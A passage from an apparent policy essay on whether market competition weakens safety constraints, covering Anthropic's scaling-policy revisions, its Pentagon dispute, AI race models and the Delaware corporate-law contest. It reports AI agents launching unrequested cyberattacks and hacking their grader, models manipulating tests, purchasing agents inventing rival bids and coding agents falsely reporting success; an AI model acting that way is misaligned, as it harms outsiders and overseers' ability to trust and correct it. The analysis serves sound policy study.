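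Lawsuits alone don't necessarily ruin an AI company. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and is still in business. It had 800 million weekly users and much better access to investors' money than Character.AI, so it could have paid a similar legal bill far more easily. Lawsuits probably hurt Character.AI, but mainly because its business was already fragile.

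The restrictions on minors make the case even harder to interpret. If they drove away many of the company's most active users, both the earlier lack of a safeguard and the later addition of one contributed to the bankruptcy. To separate the two effects, one would need to know how much the company spent on the lawsuits and how much income it lost after the restrictions.

The company's failure didn't remove its chatbots from the market either. Disney had offered $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property, which set a minimum price for an auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company announced that another buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running under its new owner with its users' data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.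 Unlike the bankrupt agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation, a bankrupt company has creditors, who have good reason to sell its chatbots to someone who will keep them running.

### Protecting the buyer and protecting others

Buyers of AI products seem to value constraints that protect them. Gusto wanted its engineers to stop bypassing permission checks, and Anthropic advertises its agents' resistance to attacks that could harm its customers. But a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime protects the victim, and the user gets nothing except perhaps moral satisfaction. Pasch's results suggest that this satisfaction is real but small, since even refusals of illicit requests won only 15% of votes.

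A constraint that protects the buyer is safe from competition only if the buyer can tell that it helps. Flattery harms the people who enjoy it, and a user who has heard only praise may never learn what a more candid model would have advised. The buyer and the user may also be different people. A parent might want a chatbot that sends a distressed teenager to a doctor, while the teenager prefers one that keeps talking. Candour can also protect outsiders, such as someone the user has quarrelled with and may owe an apology.

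The purchasing company could replace its approval rule with an automated check on spending, which would save time and still protect its money. But that check might not preserve the honesty rule. Auto mode, for instance, checks whether an agent's actions match what the user wants, and a company that wants the lowest price may not mind if its agent invents a rival bid.

Constraints that protect third parties are more likely to survive competition when they come with something buyers want. In Kireyev and Vitorino's analysis, proprietary models refused more requests but kept larger market shares because their answers were better. A buyer that wants the better model has to accept its refusals too, unless the buyer is important enough to demand an exception, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

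## Anthropic's safety commitments under pressure from rivals and customers

Nearly all agent products run on three families of models, so the constraints their developers build in reach most of the market. Anthropic is useful to follow because its strategy depends on the idea that competition can strengthen safety constraints.

### The theory of a race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company is trying to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's later explanation that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible and relies on "market-like forces" to spread them to other companies.

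Recruitment is one of these forces. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made the difference. Amodei reports that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. Even so, a safeguard that loses a developer some customers can make up for the lost sales if it attracts researchers who build better models.

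The main test of the theory has been the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments that Anthropic introduced in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

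Other companies copied the policy. In a review of its record, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 imitators. Some were slow to follow, such as Meta, which published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such documents by law.

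Companies can publish safety frameworks at little cost, so the number of frameworks is weak evidence that competition spreads expensive safeguards. Classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, provide better evidence. Anthropic developed classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated them in May 2025 along with other stricter safeguards. Some competitors then introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests, although Anthropic says the cost of its new safeguards was reasonable.

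### Giving up the promise to pause alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. For more dangerous models, it recommends much stronger safeguards to the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

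Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The pause could then make the world less safe.

The company also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing doesn't establish that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Governments have been slow to act and have prioritised economic competitiveness. Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to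 need government help.

Competition makes that last problem worse because Anthropic, unlike a developer without rivals, would lose ground every month it waited for the security to exist.

The new policy contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
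|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
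| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at the same or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, so the table omits that case. By Dafoe's account of competitive pressure, restraint should be hardest there, because a small investment in speed can decide a close contest. Anthropic promises to delay only in situations where waiting would set it back least.

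Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because it expected to lose ground to a less careful rival. No rival had overtaken it during a pause, since by its own account the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A sufficiently capable agent might likewise loosen its own constraints before anyone compared its earnings with other agents'. A study limited to companies that had lost business by pausing would miss this effect of competition.

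The policy had also changed before. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the previous one. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question mostly didn't depend on such employees stealing a model. That may be correct, but a company that writes, interprets and revises its own rules can always lower a requirement when the time comes to meet it.

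OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, published ten months before the third version of Anthropic's policy, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but it still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival released a system at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3.

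### The dispute with the Pentagon

At about the time of the revision, Anthropic refused to drop constraints that stopped the United States government from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a label can drive away other customers, because firms that sell to the Pentagon may also avoid the company's products.

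Hours later, OpenAI announced it would provide models for the department's classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics pointed out that the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

Consumers reacted differently, and Claude rose to the top of the download charts in Apple's App Store in the days after the refusal. This contrasts with Pasch's finding that people vote heavily against a chatbot that refuses their own requests. People may dislike being refused but still admire a company that refuses someone else. American customers may also have acted partly out of self-interest, since a limit on domestic surveillance protects them.

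It is hard to tell whether Anthropic gained or lost business overall, because a download brings in no money by itself. If the Pentagon's business had been worth $100 million a year and a new subscriber paid $240 a year, Anthropic would have needed about 417,000 additional subscribers to replace the income, even ignoring the cost of serving them. The dispute didn't ruin the company. By September it had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). But strong models alone could explain that success, so it doesn't establish that customers rewarded the company for its principles.

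Which models the Pentagon uses matters more to the people Anthropic's constraints protect than how much Anthropic earns. Anthropic kept its constraints and lost some Pentagon work to a competitor that accepted broader terms. The share of the Pentagon's AI systems with Anthropic's constraints must therefore have fallen, even if Anthropic's share of the consumer market rose.

The publicity was also unusual. Newspapers covered the refusal, and anyone who approved of it could download an app in a minute. A purchasing agent that declines to invent a rival bid gets no such publicity.

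### The call for a slower pace

By mid-2026 Anthropic was asking for restrictions on the whole industry. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause development together, Quartz (2026) reported. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on September 12, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace.

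Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

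The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but not to the other two, which need other companies or governments to take part.

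OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk also agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Altman's promise is the clearest example of a race to the top in this story, since he offered to match his closest rival's safeguard within hours of its announcement. However, admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to delay its models, and neither company promised to slow down alone.

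Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for the race to slow down. A limit on speed could protect the leader's position, which is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rule. The proposal could still be sincere and correct, because a cautious company and a company that wants to keep its lead could both support the same rule.

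The government's first response was a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

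In November Amodei published the sequel and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A delay is a bigger commercial sacrifice than publishing a framework, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety before speed. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic does so only sometimes, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice.

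Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to the strategy. Anthropic builds some of the most advanced models to influence its competitors, but this also pushes them to build advanced models faster. If the safeguards at the "top" are still inadequate, the added speed may create more danger than Anthropic's example removes. Amodei could answer that the competitors would have raced anyway, so the disagreement is partly about how fast they would have gone without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

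### A model in which more developers mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes dangerous. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, several competing firms each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

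If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. A simple contest helps explain why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. With one equal rival, a firm that spends 1% more raises its chance from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative gain of 0.5%. With nine equal rivals, it raises its chance from 10% to about 10.09%, a relative gain of 0.9%. The relative gain is nearly twice as large with nine rivals because more of the prize would otherwise have gone to others.

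The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100 points, and that the winner gains 50 points if there is no catastrophe. Even the winner loses 40 points on average. But if others will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out loses 60 points on average, while a firm with a 10% chance of winning loses only 58. It therefore joins, although every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. (These numbers leave out any effect of its joining on the danger, which the full model includes.)

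The pressure to keep up with rivals could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve this pressure. Similarly, a burden that slows all of Alchian's runners equally doesn't hurt any runner's chances of winning.

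In the model, governments can make the race safer by reducing the number of firms or by supporting a cautious public project, which leads private firms to be more cautious too. Limits on resources such as computing power are less reliable. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below a critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only a few developers.

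In the model, a firm can also improve matters by itself if it credibly commits to moving more carefully, because its rivals should then slow down too. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause, which was that less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. The effect depends largely on whether rivals believe the promise. Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, so competitors may never have counted on a pause, and dropping the promise may have changed their plans very little. A promise enforced by law or an outside body might have had the effect the model predicts.

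In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players took their opponent's previous behaviour into account, which gives some hope that one company's restraint can encourage restraint in others. But players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, so a company that pauses alone may be under more pressure to cut corners when it resumes. The players were not running companies, and real developers may respond more slowly because they can't see each other's choices.

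*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This supports Amodei's choice to start with embedded evaluators, because a company has more reason to go slowly if someone it trusts can confirm that its rival is doing the same.

The model fits some safety constraints better than others. Its firms care about safety because a catastrophe would hurt them, but a developer whose purchasing agent lies to a seller suffers nothing unless the lie becomes public. Having fewer rivals would make it easier for the developer to train its agents not to tell such lies, but would not give it more reason to do so.

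### Evidence that behaviour has improved under competition

The strongest case for optimism comes from the models' behaviour. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better tools for aligning them. One example is Petri, an AI system that tries to elicit deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour from another model in realistic conversations. A separate model scores the results. Developers can rerun such tests as they work to see whether a change has helped.

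Misalignment scores on Petri fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Rinehart reports significant progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but calls xAI "a different story altogether" and doesn't claim that the improvement will necessarily continue. Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, Rinehart argues that people discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes, so halting development would also halt some of that learning.

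These results are evidence against any simple claim that competition makes AI models behave worse. They are weaker evidence that competition made the models behave better, because the companies also employ researchers who care about safety for its own sake. Commercial pressure is most effective at correcting faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent's false report that its program works. It does much less to protect people other than customers from being deceived by an agent.

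Competition also doesn't ensure that every developer adopts a safeguard, as the slow spread of safety frameworks and xAI's results suggest. That matters little to customers who can choose a better product, but a great deal to anyone the worst product can harm. The attacks by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei described five months after Rinehart's article, suggest that a developer can have a serious failure even while its scores are improving.

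Test scores may also overstate the improvement if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and gives this as a reason it can't guarantee it will always have a strong case against the risk of sabotage.

Tests such as Petri could in principle help sellers deceived by a purchasing agent, because an auditor can detect lies that the sellers never discover. A developer could publish the results, and customers could compare models by their honesty towards third parties. But a company that saves $5,000 a month through its agent's lies has no financial reason to choose the model with the better score.

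## Corporate law: the contest between Delaware and other states

American legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether competition weakens rules when the people who choose them are not the people they protect. A company in the United States may incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. It can later change its legal home without moving any employees. To do so, it usually merges into a subsidiary in the new state, which requires a board recommendation and a majority shareholder vote (Kahan 2023, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*).

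States charge companies to incorporate, and Delaware earns by far the most from this. Its corporate business brings in roughly a third of the state government's revenue, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

Shareholders vote on whether to reincorporate in another state, but managers have most of the control because shareholders can vote only on moves the board proposes. Shareholders bear the consequences of the choice. For example, if the chosen state's law makes it hard to sue a director who sells the company a building at twice its value, shareholders bear the loss from the overpayment.

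### Cary's charge and Winter's reply

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of sacrificing shareholders' interests to earn fees. He argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favoured managers because managers decide where to incorporate, and that any state wanting the business would have to do the same. He expected this to cause a race to the bottom, and wanted the federal government to stop it by setting minimum standards.

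Ralph Winter, then a law professor (not the economist who worked with Nelson), replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. Loewenstein (2000) sets out this argument in *Delaware as Demon*. Investors pay less for shares in a company incorporated in a state whose law protects them poorly. The company therefore raises money on worse terms than its competitors and earns less, and its share price falls. Eventually someone buys it cheaply, reincorporates it in a state with better law and replaces the managers. Managers who foresee this will choose good law, so states will compete to provide it.

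Suppose a company would be worth $1 billion under strict rules but is worth $980 million under lax ones. A buyer who pays $980 million and restores the strict rules gains $20 million, less the cost of the takeover. If the takeover costs $50 million, no buyer will attempt it, and the managers can keep their lax rules even though every investor knows about them.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, takes a position between Cary's and Winter's. *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2002) argues that competition fails on issues where managers' and shareholders' interests diverge sharply, such as takeovers, but may work well on others. Kahan adds that, in Bebchuk's view, managers will choose a harmful law only if the damage to the company isn't too large compared with what they gain.

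A simple inequality shows why. Let *s* be the fraction of the company's shares that a manager owns, *L* the loss in value of all the shares under a lax rule, and *B* the manager's private benefit from it. The manager gains from the lax rule if

*B* > *sL*

A manager who owns 1% of the billion-dollar company loses only $200,000 when its value falls by $20 million, so a private benefit of $300,000 makes the lax rule attractive. Shareholders may still block a move that would obviously cost them $20 million. They are less likely to notice a small loss hidden in a complicated change, and they can't force the board to propose a move to a stricter state.

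The inequality also suggests that owners should choose better rules just before they first sell shares to the public. At that point they own the whole company, so *s* is 1 and they bear all of any discount that investors demand. A study by Robert Daines and Michael Klausner, which Kahan describes, partly supports this. Only 6% of the companies they studied went public with two classes of shares, a strong defence that can give insiders far more votes than their investment would. But 43% had staggered boards, a milder defence that lets shareholders replace only some of the directors each year. Kahan suggests that investors clearly penalise dual-class shares, while staggered boards may not affect the price.

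### Is a Delaware company worth more?

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by looking at share prices. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that a statistical model predicts. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reviews eight event studies of companies that changed their legal home. All eight found positive effects, averaging 1.28%, which is more than shares typically gain when a company announces a new product or joint venture. Romano, a leading defender of state competition, concludes that it has generally benefited shareholders.

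These studies leave out the moves that managers didn't propose. The need for a shareholder vote may also have filtered out harmful moves, so we can't infer from the gains what managers would choose without one. Companies often announce a move together with other plans, which could also raise the share price. Romano found that the gains didn't differ significantly between kinds of plans, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

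In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Daines compared companies by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. From 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies had a ratio about 5% higher than similar companies elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which usually offer shareholders more than the market price.

Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that Delaware's law caused the difference. In Daines's figures, the difference jumped from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992, but the law didn't change by anything comparable. And if moving to Delaware added 5% to a company's value, companies that stayed away were giving up an easy gain, so they probably differed in some other way that also affected their value. The characteristics that researchers usually control for, such as size and type of business, explained only 13% of the variation in which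 companies chose Delaware.

*The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004) found the premium only among small companies and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. In an earlier draft, Subramanian suggested one possible explanation for the premium's disappearance, which was that Delaware had made it easier for boards to refuse takeover bids, so its law no longer stood out.

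Later findings are mixed. *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) again found higher values for Delaware companies over a 16-year period, while *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (Francis, 2015) found evidence of lower values. Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns studied mergers, which move one company's assets under the other's law. According to Kahan, they found no significant difference between mergers that moved assets into Delaware and those that moved them out.

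Even a large and stable premium wouldn't prove Winter right. Kahan points out that if states were competing effectively, the others would copy whatever made Delaware better, and the premium would disappear. Bebchuk and colleagues add that Delaware could be the best of fifty states even if competition made all fifty worse, just as the fastest runner in Alchian's example wins even if all the runners loaf.

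### Laws against takeovers

Takeovers are the hardest case for Winter's argument because they threaten managers' jobs and are supposed to keep managers honest. More than forty states have passed laws that make hostile takeovers harder. The most comprehensive event study, which Romano describes, covered forty such laws in 26 states and found that they lowered share prices by an average of 0.4%. The effect was statistically significant on the dates of newspaper reports but not on the dates of legislative events, so the finding is less certain than the number of laws suggests.

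Bebchuk and colleagues report that states with more of these takeover laws kept more of the companies based there, while California, which had none, did poorly. This fits Cary's theory. But Romano objects that lawyers were already advising companies to leave California in the early 1980s because its courts were unpredictable. When Kahan controlled for the quality of courts and the flexibility of each state's law, the number of takeover laws no longer made a significant difference.

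The politics don't fit a race between states very well either. Local companies that feared a takeover often asked their legislature for help, and legislators worried about losing jobs. Delaware is usually among the first states to change its corporate law, but it waited until more than twenty others had passed antitakeover laws of the type the Supreme Court upheld in 1987. Its own version was milder than most. Lobbying by managers probably did more than competition to spread these laws. A federal law might not have been better, since Congress also considered mostly bills that would have restricted takeovers, and a company can't escape a federal law by reincorporating.

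Winter's mechanism did work against Pennsylvania's unusually harsh law, which event studies consistently show lowered share prices. The law let companies opt out, and most public companies in the state did so after institutional investors, such as pension funds, pressured managers. The investors knew about the law, owned enough shares to make threats, and could demand a simple remedy.

### Do the other states compete?

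*The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) argues that both sides started from a false premise, because no state except Delaware was trying very hard to attract public companies. Most states charged these companies too little to profit from competing for them. Public companies that incorporated in Nevada, supposedly Delaware's main rival, brought the state about $26,200 a year that it would not otherwise have received. If Georgia had attracted 2,000 public companies, about fifteen times as many as it had at the time, it would have earned less than $9 million a year. No other state had built a court to match Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges specialise in business disputes.

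On this account, local politics shapes most states' corporate law, and Delaware only has to offer something better. Kahan and Kamar think real competition would make Delaware protect shareholders more than it does, so the problem is partly too little competition.

Romano replies that states can compete by trying to keep the companies they have. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without properly informing themselves. Within two years, 35 states had reduced directors' liability, after Delaware let shareholders vote to limit it. Several states said officially that they wanted to stop local companies from moving to Delaware. Most states copied Delaware's approach, although a race to the bottom should have favoured Indiana's, which removed liability for negligence without asking shareholders.

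Nevada has since become a more serious competitor. In 2003 it raised its maximum annual tax on companies from $85 to $11,100, and it offers managers unusually strong protection from lawsuits. Nevada companies have had to correct their accounts more often than similar companies in Delaware, which may mean that lax law attracts dishonest managers. It may also mean that small companies choose Nevada because they can't afford elaborate financial controls or frivolous lawsuits. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar, 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices.

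### Tesla, Texas and Senate Bill 21

Delaware's position looked less secure after one of its judges struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla and the company moved to Texas. Most of the companies that left had a controlling shareholder, according to Cohen Milstein's *De law making it harder to challenge certain corporate deals*. They complained that recent rulings for minority shareholders had made Delaware less friendly to business. Cohen Milstein represents shareholders in lawsuits, so it has an interest in the dispute.

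Delaware legislators responded with Senate Bill 21, which they introduced on February 17, 2025, and which became law on March 25 (Cunningham, 2025, *What Is the Furor Behind Delaware SB 21*). Hals, in the Reuters report *Delaware lawmakers approve corporate bill that critics call giveaway to billionaires*, described it as an attempt to stop leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg from moving their companies elsewhere. The state's House of Representatives said it was protecting "a critical piece of Delaware's economy and budget", according to WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signs Senate Bill 21 Strengthening Delaware’s Corporate Law*.

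The law mostly concerns deals between a company and the shareholder who controls it. Suppose the controller of a public company also owns a software firm and wants the public company to buy it. Previously, the controller could avoid strict judicial review of the deal's fairness only by getting approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either is enough, unless the controller is buying out everyone else. The law also excludes anyone with less than a third of the votes from the definition of a controlling shareholder, and it limits shareholders' right to inspect company records, which they often need to bring a lawsuit.

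*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. Around the bill's announcement, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse than the others, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Among Delaware companies, those with a shareholder who held more than 15% of the votes did a further 1.5% worse than the rest, and those with two classes of shares did 2.3% worse than those with one. Prices had hardly moved a few months earlier, when the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed the old, stricter standard, so investors seem to have been content with that standard.

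In *Were shareholders harmed by Senate Bill 21’s amendments*, however, the economic consultants Dolgoff and Duarte-Silva (2025) found no discernible effect on shareholder value. The best reason to believe Khoo and Tallarita is that share prices fell more at companies with powerful insiders, which had the most to lose from weaker rules. But the pattern could look much the same if those companies were concentrated in industries whose share prices fell that week for other reasons.

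If Khoo and Tallarita are right, only the first half of Winter's mechanism worked. Investors recognised the harm and share prices fell immediately, but the bill still became law five weeks later. The fall put little pressure on the controlling shareholders whose departure Delaware feared, because someone who controls the votes can't lose the company to a hostile bidder. If that person owns 20% of a $10 billion company, a 1.4% fall costs them $28 million, and a single favourable deal with the company might bring in more.

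It is also unclear whether investors punish companies for moving. The website Reincorporation Tracker found that share prices fell by an average of 0.22% on the day of the announcement across 47 recent cases, which is well within what chance could produce. With so few cases, the true average loss could still be about 1%.

Shareholders also challenged the new law in court, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in February 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*. The court rejected arguments that the law unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that had already arisen. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, groups the ruling with recent decisions in the Tesla case and another dispute as steps that protect the state's pro-business reputation. The judges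 may simply have thought the law constitutional. Kahan, writing about Delaware's courts in general, says their job is not to raise revenue for the state.

### Developers, deployers and the missing share price

Developers of AI agents offer models with built-in constraints and deployers choose among them, much as states offer bodies of law and companies choose where to incorporate.

| | Corporate law | AI agents |
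|---|---|---|
| Who offers the rules | States | Developers, though deployers add their own |
| Who chooses | Managers and controlling shareholders | Deployers |
| Who bears the harm | Other shareholders | Deployers, customers or outsiders, depending on the rule |
| Who can read the rules | Anyone | Often only the deployer or developer |

Corporate law and AI safety constraints are each part of a larger package, which can protect strict rules from competition. Delaware could be stricter than Nevada because companies also wanted its expert judges and a body of law that their lawyers already knew. Customers likewise keep using proprietary AI models despite their refusals. Senate Bill 21 suggests a limit to this protection. Delaware kept its courts but loosened the rules that its most powerful customers disliked, and a developer could likewise loosen a single constraint if a few large customers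 threatened to leave over it.

Sometimes a rule spreads or disappears without anyone choosing it. Research by Anderson, which Kahan cites, found that a young company's choice of law firm strongly affects where it incorporates, since sophisticated firms tend to recommend Delaware and less sophisticated ones the company's home state. A consultant who sets up purchasing agents from a standard template could similarly spread or eliminate an approval rule, even if no client had compared agents with and without it.

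The approval rule is the closer of the purchasing company's two rules to the corporate case. A manager whose bonus depends on quarterly savings might drop it, while the owners would pay for any disastrous purchase. The inequality applies here too, with *s* as the fraction of the expected losses that the manager bears. The owners can change the bonus or insist on the rule if they know what the manager has done.

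The sellers whom the honesty rule protects have no equivalent of a share price. Investors can read Delaware's statutes and quickly offer less for a company's shares, but sellers can't read an agent's prompt. An insurer might ask to see the prompt and charge the company using the agent a higher premium, but only if the insurer expected to pay for the harm. The company's own share price could make matters worse, because investors might value the company more if they learned that its agents were saving money through lies nobody else would discover.

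Unlike most victims of an AI agent, shareholders can also demand a discount before they invest, vote on some changes and sell their shares if they dislike the rest. A seller agrees to a price but has no say in the instructions given to the agent that negotiated it, and someone whose computer an agent attacks has agreed to nothing. Romano's case for leaving corporate law to the states rests partly on the assumption that managers and shareholders bear nearly all the costs and that harm to outsiders is insignificant. So competition could still eliminate the honesty rule even if Winter was completely right about shareholders.

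*Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) argues that competition between states can produce only deregulation and puts corporations beyond democratic control. Loewenstein had already cast doubt on this by arguing that outsiders rely mainly on other laws, such as those on public safety and pollution, which a company can't avoid by changing its legal home. States may weaken those laws to attract factories, but that is a separate contest. A law against deceiving sellers could work in the same way if it applied wherever the seller was, whichever model the buyer's agent ran on. Deployers would then gain nothing by choosing a model with weaker constraints against lying, as long as someone could catch the lies.

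## Environmental regulation: do strict rules drive business away?

A company can change its legal home without moving any employees, but it has to produce somewhere else to escape a state's pollution law. States want factories for the wages and taxes they bring, so one state may weaken its pollution rules to attract them, and its neighbours may follow to keep the ones they have. Fear of such a race to the bottom has long been one of the main arguments for national environmental law in the United States, where Congress introduced national air-quality standards in 1970.

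### A game between two states

Suppose two identical states have ten factories each. Each factory brings residents $10 million a year in wages and taxes. Under lax rules, its pollution also does residents $3 million of harm a year, which strict rules would prevent. If only one state has lax rules, five of the other state's factories move there. The table shows the net gain to each state's residents in millions of dollars a year, with State A's figure first.

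| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A strict | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| State A lax | 105, 50 | 70, 70 |

Each state gains more from lax rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore relax their rules and end up with 70, when they would have had 100 if both had stayed strict, and neither gains a factory. A national minimum standard would prevent this by removing the lax option.

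The result depends on how many factories would move. If only two in ten moved, a strict state with a lax neighbour would keep eight factories and gain 80, more than the 70 it would get by copying the neighbour. If four moved, neither state would gain by weakening its rules first, but each would follow if the other did. In general, a state with a lax neighbour does better to stay strict if the share of factories it would lose is smaller than the share of a factory's benefit that pollution would cancel, which is 30% here.

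### Revesz's objection

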